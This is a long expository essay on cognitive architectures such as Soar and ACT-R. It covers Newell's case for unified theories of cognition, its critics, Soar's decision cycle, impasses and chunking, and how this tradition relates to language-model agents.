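# Cognitive architectures as a predicted route to general intelligence: Soar, ACT-R and the integrative AGI designs

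## What a cognitive architecture is and what it was expected to deliver

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed structure of a mind, detailed enough to run as a computer program. It specifies what kinds of memory a mind has, how it picks its next step and how it learns, but not what a particular person knows. Psychologists and computer scientists have been building such programs since around 1980. The two oldest and most widely used are Soar and ACT-R, both with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the builders wanted to explain how people think. Others wanted a machine that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, which later became known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Allen Newell, the computer scientist who did most to start the field, saw these two goals as a single project.

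The word "architecture" comes from computing. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, explain it with a word processor. The program offers a fixed set of commands, and its owner can use them to write a letter or a calculus textbook. The commands are the architecture and the document is the content. They carry the same division over to the mind and compress it into a formula:

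behavior = architecture × content

Because the two factors are multiplied, there is no behavior if either is zero. They define a cognitive architecture as a theory of "the fixed mechanisms and structures that underlie ..." Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, defines it more broadly as the task-independent machinery that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge, where an agent is any program that perceives a situation and acts in it. Laird's definition need not concern people, as the earlier one does, and this difference considerably affects what one should expect an architecture to deliver.

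### Fixed structure and added knowledge

Lehman and colleagues describe a person faced with a ten-pound turkey who has eaten turkey but never cooked one. This everyday example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of cognitive architectures.

*Working memory* is the small, changing store of what the cook is attending to, such as the goal of serving dinner at seven, the bird on the counter and the cold oven. *Long-term memory* holds everything else the cook knows. Soar divides it into a procedural store for skills, a semantic store for facts (undercooked poultry is unsafe) and an episodic store for remembered events (the evening the guests ate at ten).

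Cognitive architectures usually encode a skill as *production rules*, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. One of the cook's rules might be: if the goal is to roast something and the oven is cold, then turn the oven on. Firing the rule changes working memory or sends a command to the hands, and the new situation then matches other rules. Rules don't call one another by name, and the programmer doesn't fix their order in advance as in a conventional program, so a rule about smoke can fire halfway through the chopping.

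A cognitive architecture is the part of a mind that stays the same whether a cook is roasting a turkey, solving equations or driving a car. In each task, rules match against working memory, facts need a cue to be recalled, and experience adds new entries to memory. What the cook knows about turkeys, ovens and recipes is content. Laird (2022) draws this boundary strictly in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, where learning can change what the memories hold but not the modules or the connections between them. For example, ruining a turkey would give the cook some new rules and a memory of the event.

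Alongside this division, Laird makes the bolder claim that complex thought consists of long runs of steps, with no extra module for planning, for language or for reflecting on one's own thinking. In models of human behavior, each step takes about 50 milliseconds to select and carry out. If he is right, engineers have to design only a small part of the system, and the rest is knowledge. That knowledge may still be hard to supply, and an early attempt to supply it went badly.

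### From the Logic Theorist to the AGI designs

This line of work began with Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank, and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon. Their Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and found its first proof on 9 August 1956. *Allen Newell*, Simon's (1997) memoir of his colleague, presents the early programs as steps toward understanding the human mind. Logic was almost incidental to that aim, and the Logic Theorist accordingly relied on rules of thumb like those that people use.

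When Newell's group compared their earlier program with transcripts of volunteers thinking aloud over logic problems, they found that the volunteers worked much more from the goal. The General Problem Solver (GPS), begun in 1957, was designed to do the same. It compared the current situation with the goal and picked an action that would reduce the most important difference. If the action was not yet possible, it treated the obstacle as a new problem. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, gives the example of a traveler from Pittsburgh to California who needs a flight, and so first needs a ticket and a way to the airport. GPS kept the machinery for solving problems separate from the description of the particular task. This was the first form of the architecture idea, and it was why Newell later singled out GPS as the first program with any pretension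 to generality.

GPS also characteristically failed by pursuing subgoals within subgoals, with no way for its upper levels to regain control. In the 1960s, Newell and Simon found a remedy in the production system, a program made up of production rules and a working memory. They derived the rule notation from the transcripts by writing down which conditions held at each point and what the person did next, with each pair forming a rule.

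By 1975 Newell's group wanted to know whether production systems could grow very large. They soon concluded that nobody could write that many rules by hand and that people would have to instruct the system instead. None of the systems they built could take general instructions, and none reached a reasonable size. Newell described the project as "a first-class failure," though it produced the OPS family of rule languages, among other useful things. John McDermott, a member of the project, used OPS to write R1, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was one of the first AI programs in daily commercial use.

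In 1982, Newell and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, followed with Soar. The name comes from "state, operator and result," the parts of a single problem-solving step. When Soar's rules do not determine what to do next, the system treats that choice as a new problem and stores the solution as a new rule. Laird and Rosenbloom recall that in the summer of 1983 the three decided to place their "intellectual bets" on Soar as an architecture for general intelligence. Psychology was secondary at that stage because they based the design on what a problem solver needs to do. It became more prominent in 1987, when Newell used lectures at Harvard to present Soar as a candidate *unified theory of cognition*, his name for a single set of mechanisms meant to explain all of human thought. Since then, Laird writes, the main focus has returned to AI agents in robots, computer games and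 large simulations, with some detailed modeling of people.

ACT-R came out of psychology. John Anderson, a psychologist, had worked on human memory since the early 1970s, and his first architecture was called ACT, for "Adaptive Control of Thought," according to *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025). The R, added later, stands for "rational." ACT-R combines production rules with numerical quantities that determine which memories come to mind and how quickly, so a model can predict how long a person will take over a task as well as what the person will do. Newell credited ACT*, a version from the early 1980s, with setting the first standard that any candidate unified theory had to meet. In Laird's comparison, ACT-R is meant primarily to model human behavior and secondarily to build general agents, while Soar has the same two goals in the opposite order. Work on human skill still draws on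 both architectures. *Toward an Integrated Cognitive–Ergonomic Architecture for Human–Machine Interaction* (2026), for example, reviews them as ways to model what a welder does.

In the 2000s a looser group of researchers gathered under the new name AGI. Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, which combines several kinds of memory, reasoning and learning in one system. Pei Wang had started NARS in the 1990s, basing it on a single logic for reasoning with too little knowledge and time. Stan Franklin's LIDA, at the University of Memphis, builds on Global Workspace Theory, a psychological account of attention and consciousness. General intelligence was the stated goal of Goertzel and Wang, while Franklin's group stayed closer to psychology.

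### Resembling people and getting things done

Because these aims are so mixed, it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of success for evidence of another. *Psychological fidelity* is how closely a model reproduces human response times, errors, learning curves or brain activity. *Capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system completes, however it does so.

In chess, simulating human thought and building a capable machine led to very different designs. In 1957 and 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program, NSS, to simulate the way people play. It was weak, and critics of artificial intelligence liked to point out that a ten-year-old had beaten it. Simon replies that they had missed its purpose, which was to show how a highly selective search, guided by goals and rules of thumb, could produce intelligent play. While working on the program, Newell had noticed that only 4,000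 to 5,000 different legal moves can arise in chess. Some twenty years later, a chance discussion of that fact led to special hardware for the chess machine HI-TECH. The hardware stored all of these moves and tested them in parallel, which was a good design for a chess machine but unlike the way people play.

The same tension appears in the two main architectures. ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of buffers that hold one item each, whereas Soar sets no limit. In Laird's assessment, Soar's choice can make complex agents easier to develop but makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory, while ACT-R's limits lead those who apply it to real-world tasks to add special-purpose buffers. In this case, a constraint that helps in modeling people makes engineering harder, though some human limits may serve a purpose that engineers have missed. A good fit to human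 data and a gain in what the system can do therefore need separate evidence.

### Predicting a route and predicting a date

A *route forecast* predicts which kind of research will produce general intelligence, and it can be right or wrong even if it includes no date. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) made an unusually clear one in *SOAR*. They expected their system to work on the full range of tasks, from the routine to the extremely difficult and open-ended, use whatever problem-solving methods those tasks required, and learn about every aspect of them. By then it had run most of the field's standard toy puzzles and reproduced about a quarter of what R1 could do. Its designers thought this was enough to show that the rest could be achieved with more work.

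They acknowledged that Soar could not yet plan deliberately, pick up new tasks on its own, invent new ways to represent a problem, learn from instruction or reading, or recover from learning something wrong. They said any of these might require a change in the architecture, though they expected most to need no major extension.

That modest expectation has held up for planning, which in Laird's account of the current system arises from the same process that deals with any other gap in knowledge. But the architecture has grown in other areas. The 1987 design kept all long-term knowledge in production rules and had one learning mechanism. Soar now also has separate semantic and episodic memories, reinforcement learning (adjusting choices according to reward) and a system for visual and spatial reasoning. Adding parts is reasonable in a research program and does not refute this one, but the additions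 suggest that the fixed part of a mind is larger than Soar's designers had hoped.

The Soar group was cautious about timing. In *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) claimed only to "take a step" toward analyzing Soar as a basis for general intelligence. A year later, Laird and Rosenbloom wrote that after ten years it still felt too early to predict the system's eventual fate. Researchers on Soar and ACT-R mostly proposed a route to general intelligence without a timetable. Some of the AGI designers also named years, partly as *conditional forecasts*, which hold only if a stated condition, such as adequate funding, is met. The predicted route and date can fail independently. General AI might arrive in the decade someone named but by a method that person had dismissed, and it would be odd to count that as foresight about the mind.

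### The question that language models raise

The systems with the broadest capability today are *large language models* (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numerical weights, that its developers train on very large amounts of text and usually train further by reinforcement learning. It produces text, which can include commands to other software. Whatever the network uses to store facts, skills and events emerges in training, rather than being laid out by its designers as separate stores.

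The model usually runs inside an *agent scaffold*, or harness, which is software that supplies memory, gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, runs it in a loop until the task is finished, and recovers from errors. Work on these agents has brought back the older vocabulary of cognitive architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) introduces cognitive architectures to people who build such agents, with Soar as the canonical example. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system controlled by Soar itself. When Soar's own rules don't determine what to do next, the system queries a language model and turns the answer into a permanent new rule.

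The broad route to general AI capability seems to have run through trained networks, which is initial evidence that expertise in modeling the mind did not help architecture builders foresee it. The scaffolds built around language models count in the builders' favor only if they closely resemble cognitive architectures. Any program that works for hours on one task needs somewhere to keep notes and a loop to run in, and an engineer who had never heard of Newell would have included both. The architecture researchers have a stronger claim if specific mechanisms they described first reappear in the scaffolds, and if a language model can do things with those mechanisms that it cannot do without them.

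## Why fitting human data was expected to lead to general machines

Newell treated psychology and machine intelligence as a single project because of an argument about evidence. He never set it out as a list, but his writings from 1973 to 1992 support this reconstruction:

1. People are the only known example of general intelligence. (Psychology)
2. One mind, with one fixed set of mechanisms, produces everything a person does. (Psychology)
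3. Measurements of people doing many different tasks can therefore narrow down what those mechanisms are. (Psychology)
4. A program that matches people on all those tasks will contain the mechanisms that general intelligence needs. (Engineering)
5. Building such a program is therefore a good way to build a generally intelligent machine. (Engineering)

Someone who only wants to explain how people think can accept the claims about psychology without accepting those about engineering. The engineering claims need further support, and Newell's texts offer less for them than for the psychological claims.

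### One program for many tasks

Newell's *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973) comments on a symposium of experimental psychologists, most of whose work he admired. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that people in the field were studying, from the moon illusion to the ease of remembering the last items on a list. He also listed 24 either/or questions behind the experiments, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Experimenters hardly ever settled these questions, and he doubted that thirty more years of equally good papers would add up to a science of the mind.

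He thought the trouble was that people can do the same task in different ways. To predict what someone will do, a psychologist has to work out their likely method from their goal, the task and the fixed structure of their mind. Without the fixed structure, somebody can always think of another method that would explain the result. One of his examples was David Klahr's work on how quickly people can say how many dots they see. For small groups, each extra dot added 66 milliseconds. The figure fell to 25 milliseconds when Klahr kept only the responses that one person made without moving their eyes, because the earlier figure had averaged over more than one way of doing the task.

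Most theories left out the *control structure*, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Without one, a theorist modeling memory can write a new procedure for every experiment. Newell found this fault even in the influential memory model of Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin. He suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or keep their many small tasks and construct a single program that would read the instructions for each and carry them out. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), this last idea occupied much of his later career and led to Soar.

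Newell compared the psychologist's problem to identifying a computer's machine language from the output of its programs, without seeing any code. Almost any method can run on almost any control structure, but the time and memory it needs depend on the structure. These differences should reveal which structure is at work if the tasks are numerous and varied enough, which is why response times mattered so much to Newell. A theorist who has to explain both typing and logic puzzles with the same mechanism and the same timings has much less freedom to fit the data than one who can use a different mechanism for each.

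In his 1973 paper, Newell made no promise about machines. He described artificial intelligence as a distinct enterprise, and he thought it was accumulating results better than psychology because new programs kept doing what earlier ones had done and more. At that point he wanted psychologists to learn from engineers.

Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* used Soar to show what a theory of the whole mind might look like. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) lists what the book covered: quick button-press responses, typing, memory, skill learning, arithmetic puzzles, syllogisms, simple language tasks and the stages by which children come to understand a balance beam. Newell admitted that the treatments varied in depth and adequacy.

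The book also stated the premise about a single mind most directly. "It is one mind that minds them all," Newell wrote (quoted in the retrospective *Unified Theories of Cognition: Newell's Vision after 25 Years*). He allowed that the mind might have modules, but insisted that they must mesh to produce behavior. In *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992), a commentary on Newell, the philosopher Patrick Suppes suggested instead that cognition might consist of many distinct modules, only a few of which solve problems the way Soar does. Language was his main candidate for a separate module.

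Newell replied that modules still have to work together, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. If typing and grammar use different mechanisms that are only weakly connected, data on typing barely constrain a theory of grammar. His argument from many tasks works only if the tasks share a good number of mechanisms, and we need experiments to establish how much they share.

### Symbols as the link between people and machines

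The main support for carrying mechanisms over from people to machines came from Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The lecture defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can *designate* an object, which means that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can also *interpret* an expression that designates a process, by carrying out the process.

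Their hypothesis was that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could be organized to be generally intelligent. They used general intelligence to mean the scope of intelligence seen in human action, where behavior suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

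Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical claim that "could indeed be false." They looked to working AI programs for evidence of sufficiency and to psychology for evidence of necessity, since people were the intelligent systems they knew best. They also counted the lack of an equally specific rival theory in its favor, though that support would disappear if someone produced one.

If the physical symbol system hypothesis is right, people and intelligent machines belong to the same class, and a mechanism found in one might well be useful in the other. GPS, which grew out of transcripts of people thinking aloud, was already an example. But the class is very large, and Newell and Simon noted its strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers. They claimed that some way of organizing such a system would make it intelligent, which leaves open whether the human way is the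 only one, the best one or the easiest to find.

The hypothesis also becomes harder to refute as the meaning of "symbol" widens. Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* reports an objection by the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if any signal counts as a symbol, anyone who is not a dualist or a mystic will take sufficiency for granted. On that reading, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can run on digital hardware, which is too weak a claim to guide research.

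### What the time scales rule out

Newell used the speed of human thought to reduce the number of possible designs before fitting any model in detail. He divided human cognition into levels, each about ten times slower than the one below. The table gives the levels as Rosenbloom and colleagues describe them, with examples from the cook and the turkey.

| Approximate time | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
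| Longer than 10 seconds | Rational band | Planning the afternoon around dinner at seven |
| 10 seconds | Attaining a goal | Getting the oven set |
| 1 second | Combining simple operations | Reaching for the dial and turning it |
| 100 milliseconds | Elementary deliberate operation | Choosing to turn the oven on |
| 10 milliseconds | Symbol access | Retrieving what one knows about ovens |
| Shorter than 10 milliseconds | Neural band | Signals passing between neurons |

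The four levels from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds form the *cognitive band*, where Soar's designers concentrated their work. Laird's figure of 50 milliseconds for a single step in Soar belongs at the 100-millisecond level, because the levels are only orders of magnitude.

The limits follow from simple arithmetic. Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a set of course notes on the 1990 book, describes the method as combining the properties of neurons with the known speed of tasks such as recognizing an object. Neurons fire in milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond operation has room for only a few neural events in a row. A 100-millisecond choice has room for about ten memory accesses in sequence. A theory therefore cannot have a person check thousands of memories one by one before each small decision. Since people clearly store more than a few memories, the mind must search them in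 parallel. In Soar, all the rules that match the situation fire in parallel, and a separate procedure then makes the choice.

This argument is powerful for psychology because it rules out a large family of designs without any new experiments. It is much less useful to engineers, because the limit comes from the slowness of neurons, and a computer chip can search thousands of entries one after another in far less than 100 milliseconds. Rosenbloom and colleagues acknowledged that artificial cognition could have something quite different underneath the cognitive band. But they thought engineers should still care about the band, because they made the testable prediction that models built at the neural level would need its higher levels of organization to perform complex tasks, and that purely logical models would need its rules of thumb to run fast enough.

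### Simon's smaller theories

Simon shared in nearly all of the early work but did not follow Newell into unified theories. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he said that he and others aimed instead at "models of middle range." He cited GPS for solving problems, EPAM for learning lists of words, and ISAAC for reading and solving physics problems written in English. Each brought together a large body of data without trying to cover the whole mind. Simon said he did not mean to belittle the efforts of Newell and others.

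Simon's reason was that science advances by dividing problems up. Biologists worked out the laws of heredity long before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and without needing to know about quarks. Similarly, he argued, psychologists can study how an expert performs without explaining how they became one, and can study grammar to some extent apart from meaning.

The genetics example is a weak objection to Newell, who also separated levels and worked at only one of them. He objected to theories of the same mind, at the same level, that made incompatible assumptions about what happens next. He had raised a version of this objection in 1973 about a chess model by Simon and William Chase, which he praised as nearly complete but which lacked a psychologically realistic control structure. Simon's separation of expertise from its origins is a better reply, because it shows that an explanation can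 be useful before there is a complete theory of the mind.

Even if Simon was right about psychology, someone who wanted to build a general machine would still have to join the smaller programs together, though they would not have to do it the way the human mind does.

### Theory and implementation detail

Cooper and Shallice made the most thorough attack on Newell's method in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They accepted that unified theories were possible. But psychology had already produced grand theories in the 1930s, and they thought Newell had not shown how his would avoid the same difficulties.

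They also raised the problem of *irrelevant specification*. A program will not run until its programmers have settled every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. When the program then matches or fails to match human data, it can be hard to tell whether the theory or one of the other details is responsible. For example, Soar's programmers worked hard on fast ways to match rules against working memory, and a reader can safely treat the matching algorithm as engineering. Soar's original single store of rules is harder to classify. It was either a claim about the human mind, which was retracted when separate memories were added later, or a convenience, in which case the theory included fewer claims about the mind than it appeared to.

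They judged that Soar had insecure methodological foundations, was poorly specified as a theory, and did not hold up under close empirical testing.

Newell died in 1992, but he had answered some of this in advance. He presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and said the field was not ready to settle on one. *In Pursuit of Mind* quotes his rule for competing theories, "Anything you can do, I can do," and his comparison of the competition to a high jump in which the bar keeps rising. It also reports his view that researchers should try to change a theory to fit contrary evidence before discarding it. The time scales also help with irrelevant specification, because they give a reason to ignore program details that make no difference at 10 milliseconds or slower.

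These replies are reasonable as a defense of a young research program but less persuasive as a defense of Soar as a description of the mind, since a theory that keeps changing to fit the data is hard to refute. Cooper and Shallice asked for rigorous empirical testing, and Anderson and Lebiere (2003) later attached measures to Newell's own criteria in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*. Statisticians have separate objections to treating a good fit as evidence for a model.

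### From explaining people to building machines

If Newell was right about psychology, there is a good argument for the engineering conclusion. Unlike a verbal theory, a theory of problem solving written as a program can itself solve problems. Simon observed that information-processing theories "actually perform the tasks whose performance they explain." A complete model of a person would therefore be a generally intelligent machine. Nobody had a complete model, however, so the forecast that this route would lead to general intelligence depended on a less certain assumption, that incomplete models would come closer to general capability as they fit human data better.

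The best evidence for this is a law of learning. Across many tasks, the time a person needs falls with practice according to a power law:

T = aN⁻ᵇ

Here T is the time taken on the Nth attempt, a is the time taken on the first, and b sets how fast the person improves. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same fraction. According to Rosenbloom and colleagues, this regularity led to a model of human practice, which researchers then turned into a general learning mechanism for machines. In Soar, this mechanism, called *chunking*, stores the solution to a problem as a new rule. Human data therefore suggested a useful mechanism, but other mechanisms can produce a similar curve, and the evidence that chunking was useful came from running it in artificial systems.

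Simon's paper also implies a reason to expect such successes to be limited. He wrote that the shape of a gelatin dessert can be predicted only from its mold, not from the properties of gelatin. Similarly, when people adapt perfectly to a task, their behavior reflects the task, so psychologists who want to learn about the mind have to look for the limits that stop people from doing better. The data that best identify a human architecture therefore largely measure its shortcomings, such as how little people can hold in mind and how long they take to recall a word, and an engineer may have no reason to copy these.

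Simon noted that psychologists often avoid the question of what people already know by testing college sophomores on "mainly contentless tasks." This makes sense for isolating the fixed structure of the mind, but most of what makes people capable is their knowledge. A program could match the results of every such experiment and still be unable to cook a turkey or read a contract.

Newell's comparison with machine language raises a similar doubt. He needed differences in timing to identify the human control structure because many other structures could perform the same tasks. Anderson and Lebiere point out that his first criterion for a theory, flexible behavior, originally meant *computational universality*, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Ordinary computers have this ability. If human data identify one of many designs that could all perform the tasks,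 they may lead to a working design, but they give no reason to think that the others will fail.

Several findings could have refuted parts of the argument. If psychologists had shown that different abilities share almost no machinery, data from many tasks would not have converged on one set of mechanisms. If two very different architectures had fitted the same wide range of data equally well, researchers could not have chosen between them on that data alone. And if successive versions of an architecture had matched people more closely without being able to do more, that would have refuted the claim that a better fit brings greater capability. Laird's comparison of working memory in ACT-R and Soar is a small piece of evidence of this last kind.

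The claim that engineers *had* to take this route was easier to refute, because a single generally capable machine built another way would disprove it. Language models come close to being that machine. They are trained on text that people wrote, but the text doesn't record how long those people took to think of it. Nobody designed the organization of the cognitive band into these networks, yet they perform complex tasks, contrary to what Rosenbloom and colleagues expected of models built at the neural level. Training may have produced a similar organization inside the networks, in which case part of Newell's picture of the mind could still be right, but the developers did not have to work out that organization from response times first.

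## Soar: how it decides, gets stuck and learns

Newell and his students built Soar to turn this view of the mind into a working program. Its design follows from the idea that an agent should act at once when it knows what to do, and otherwise treat finding out as its next problem. The designers wanted to see how far a small number of mechanisms could take this idea.

### The decision cycle

Soar acts by choosing *operators*. An operator may be a physical action, such as filling a jug, or a mental one, such as adding two numbers. Soar spreads the knowledge about an operator over several rules, which propose it, evaluate it or carry it out. In earlier production systems, a rule was usually itself an action, and the program had to choose which rule to fire.

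Take an agent with a tap and two jugs, one with room for 5 units of water and one with room for 3. In the current version of Soar, as Laird describes it, the agent repeats this cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Input. Perception adds its data to working memory, along with anything the agent has just retrieved from long-term memory. Here the data show two empty jugs.
2. Proposal and evaluation. All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel, in waves, until no more can fire. Some draw simple conclusions, such as how much room a jug has left. Others propose operators or attach *preferences* to them. A preference marks an operator as acceptable, rejected, best, worst, better than another or equal to it.
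3. Selection. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator. It contains no knowledge of jugs or of any other task.
4. Application. Rules that match the chosen operator fire and carry it out, by changing working memory or preparing a command to the motor system.
5. Output. Soar sends the commands to the motor system and other modules, and the cycle starts again.

Proposals last only as long as the facts behind them. If a bystander fills the small jug, the proposal to fill it disappears without any rule deleting it. An operator's changes, however, persist. This arrangement lets an agent respond quickly to its surroundings, provided the decision cycle is fast. The early experiments ran at about one decision per second, and by 1989 Soar made about ten on a workstation. Laird says real-time behavior requires around 50 milliseconds per decision, and reports that Soar now achieves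 this even with millions of items in long-term memory.

### Impasses and substates

Sometimes the preferences don't single out an operator, or the agent can't carry out the one it has chosen. Soar treats either case as an *impasse* and automatically creates a *substate*, a separate area of working memory for resolving it.

| Impasse | What is missing | What usually happens in the substate |
|---|---|---|
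| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | The agent works out a new one |
| Tie | Several operators are acceptable and nothing separates them | It compares them, often by trying each in imagination |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict one another | It works out which operator should win |
| Operator no-change | The chosen operator stays selected without finishing | It breaks the operator into smaller ones, or waits for a slow action to end |

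The same decision cycle runs inside the substate, with access to everything in the states above it. A substate can reach an impasse of its own, so a hard problem produces a stack of substates. As soon as a decision becomes possible in a higher state, Soar discards everything below that state. Laird gives the example of a robot deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. The robot stops deliberating and moves the remaining block.

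In 1987 every goal in Soar arose from an impasse, which Laird and colleagues considered the most novel feature of the design. Planning, breaking up a task and the standard search methods therefore needed no modules of their own. If one rule scores positions and another prefers moves that lead to higher scores, the agent improves its position step by step, which is called hill climbing. If the agent also knows that an opponent makes every second move, the same mechanisms produce the minimax search used in chess programs. By 1989 Soar had reproduced more than 30 search methods, according to Rosenbloom and colleagues. This was good evidence that a few mechanisms could do the work of many programs, though most of the tests were on small puzzles.

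### A puzzle with two jugs

Laird and colleagues list a water-jug problem among the puzzles Soar had solved by 1987. The version here illustrates the mechanisms they describe and is not a record of one of their runs. The agent has to get exactly 1 unit into the smaller jug. It can fill a jug, empty a jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Each state is a pair of numbers, with the larger jug first, so (0,3) means the larger jug is empty and the smaller one is full.

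Suppose that the agent has a rule rejecting any move back to a state it has already visited. On the shortest solution, this leaves two candidates at every step:

| State | Remaining candidates | Right choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Fill the larger; fill the smaller | Fill the smaller | (0,3) |
| (0,3) | Fill the larger; pour the smaller into the larger | Pour | (3,0) |
| (3,0) | Fill the larger; fill the smaller | Fill the smaller | (3,3) |
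| (3,3) | Fill the larger; pour the smaller into the larger | Pour | (5,1) |

In the last step the larger jug has room for only 2 of the 3 units, so 1 unit stays behind.

On the first run, the agent has no rule for choosing which jug to fill first, so the moves tie at (0,0) and Soar creates a substate. The agent also has no rule for scoring either move, so Soar falls back on some fifty general rules that come with the system. These handle a tie by trying out a candidate on an imagined copy of the situation. If the agent tries filling the smaller jug, it reaches an imagined (0,3), where another tie creates another substate. If it happens to pick the right candidate each time, it reaches (5,1) four levels down. If it starts with the larger jug, it can still succeed, but needs at least six moves.

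The imagined success first resolves the innermost tie, at (3,3), with a preference for pouring. This completes the search one level up and produces a preference for filling the smaller jug at (3,0). The process repeats at each level until it resolves the original tie at (0,0).

Each time a substate delivers a result, chunking builds a rule. Soar starts with the result, here the preference for pouring at (3,3), and finds the rule that created it. It then looks at the data that this rule tested. Data that existed before the substate become conditions of the new rule. For data created inside the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that created them and repeats the process. What comes out is a rule like this:

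> If the goal is 1 unit in the smaller jug, the smaller jug holds 3 units, the larger jug has room for 2, and pouring the smaller into the larger is a candidate, then pouring is best.

The color of the jugs is not in the rule because it did not affect the result. The four ties produce four such rules. On a second run, these rules fire during the proposal phase, no tie occurs, and the agent gets from (0,0) to (5,1) in four decisions. The rules also help on the first run, because by the time the agent actually reaches (0,3), it has already learned a rule from imagining that state.

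How widely a learned rule applies depends on how the programmer described the problem. If the agent's rules compare amounts instead of testing for particular numbers, chunking can produce a more general rule, which favors pouring the smaller jug into the larger whenever the smaller holds more than the larger has room for and the excess equals the goal. That rule would also work for jugs with capacities of 7 and 4 units, holding 5 and 4, when the goal is 2.

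Laird and colleagues measured this effect on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. They had Soar learn a full set of move sequences for solving it. Without sharing between sequences, these would have taken 170 rules. A plain description of the board reduced the number to 112, and a description of each tile's position relative to where it belonged reduced it to 61. That is a large gain in generality from a simple learning mechanism, but the researchers had to find the better description themselves.

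### How much practice helped

In another experiment with the eight puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without learning, 15 while learning, and 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. Practice on a different eight puzzle reduced the number from 20 to 16.

R1-Soar, the partial copy of the computer-configuration program R1, was a more realistic test. On one small order, a version with no hints about which operators to prefer took 1,731 decisions, or about 29 minutes. Two handwritten hints cut this to 243 decisions, and eight more cut it to 150. With chunking on and no hints, Soar took 485 decisions and learned 59 rules, and it then needed 7 decisions when it repeated the order.

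The fall from 1,731 to 485 is the more impressive result, because Soar was using what it had learned in one part of an unfamiliar problem to solve another. The figure of 7 comes from repeating an order it had already completed. In a larger test with fifteen orders, Laird and colleagues found that rules learned on one order had only a small effect on the others, and that some of them did harm. Two rounds of learning cut the number of decisions by 84 percent, but the second round helped only when Soar repeated the same orders. They also noted that many of the original rules tested specific numbers where a comparison would have worked, which limited what could carry over. The experiments showed that Soar could learn rules that reduced its need to search, but not that extensive practice would make it an expert at configuring computers.

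The evidence linking chunking to human practice comes mostly from before Soar. Rosenbloom and Newell had built an earlier version of chunking, in which each chunk had three rules and the programmer fixed the goal hierarchy in advance. Its speed on simple perceptual and motor tasks improved according to the power law. Chunks for small, common parts of a task are useful often, but chunks for larger parts fit fewer situations, which would explain why the gains diminish. Soar uses a more flexible form of the same mechanism, which makes its connection to human learning plausible. More direct evidence came much later from PROPS, a Soar agent that Laird credits with reproducing human learning curves for mental arithmetic and text editing.

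With a little guidance, Soar learned to subtract through chunking. Rosenbloom and colleagues gave it nine simple operators, such as writing a digit, adding ten and moving one column to the left, but no procedure for combining them. After a few problems it could do any subtraction with a positive answer. One of the rules it learned was to borrow when the bottom digit is larger than the top one. But Soar treated a problem as solved once every column had an answer, right or wrong, so someone had to advise it which operators to try first. In another version, which started with a full procedure, the learned rules made Soar write the digits of all the columns at the same time. The researchers called this "not very realistic motor behavior" and switched off chunking for the steps that involved writing.

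### Rules that cost too much or cover too much

Learning can also slow a system down. Each condition in a rule works like a database query, and a rule with several loosely related conditions may match working memory in a vast number of combinations. Soar has to do this matching whether or not the rule is useful. Milind Tambe and Newell described the problem in *Some Chunks Are Expensive* (1988). Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish it from the slowdown caused by having a great many rules, even if each is quick to match.

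Tambe and Rosenbloom addressed the rules that were slow to match by restricting how rules could describe data, so that the time to match a rule grew at worst in proportion to its number of conditions. The group looked to parallel computers to handle the large number of rules. A version for a machine with up to 20 processors worked, but one for the Connection Machine, which had tens of thousands, failed because matching could require an exponentially growing amount of memory. Both problems seem to be under control today. Laird reports agents with millions of rules, facts or episodes that still react in real time, and cites tests by Mazin Assanie in which chunking saved far more time than it used.

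Over-general rules are a more basic problem, because they come from the agent's own reasoning. Suppose the jug agent never checks whether the tap is working when it imagines filling a jug. The rule it learns will lack that check too, and will recommend the tap during a water outage. In R1-Soar, some such rules led the search down the wrong path, and recovering took time.

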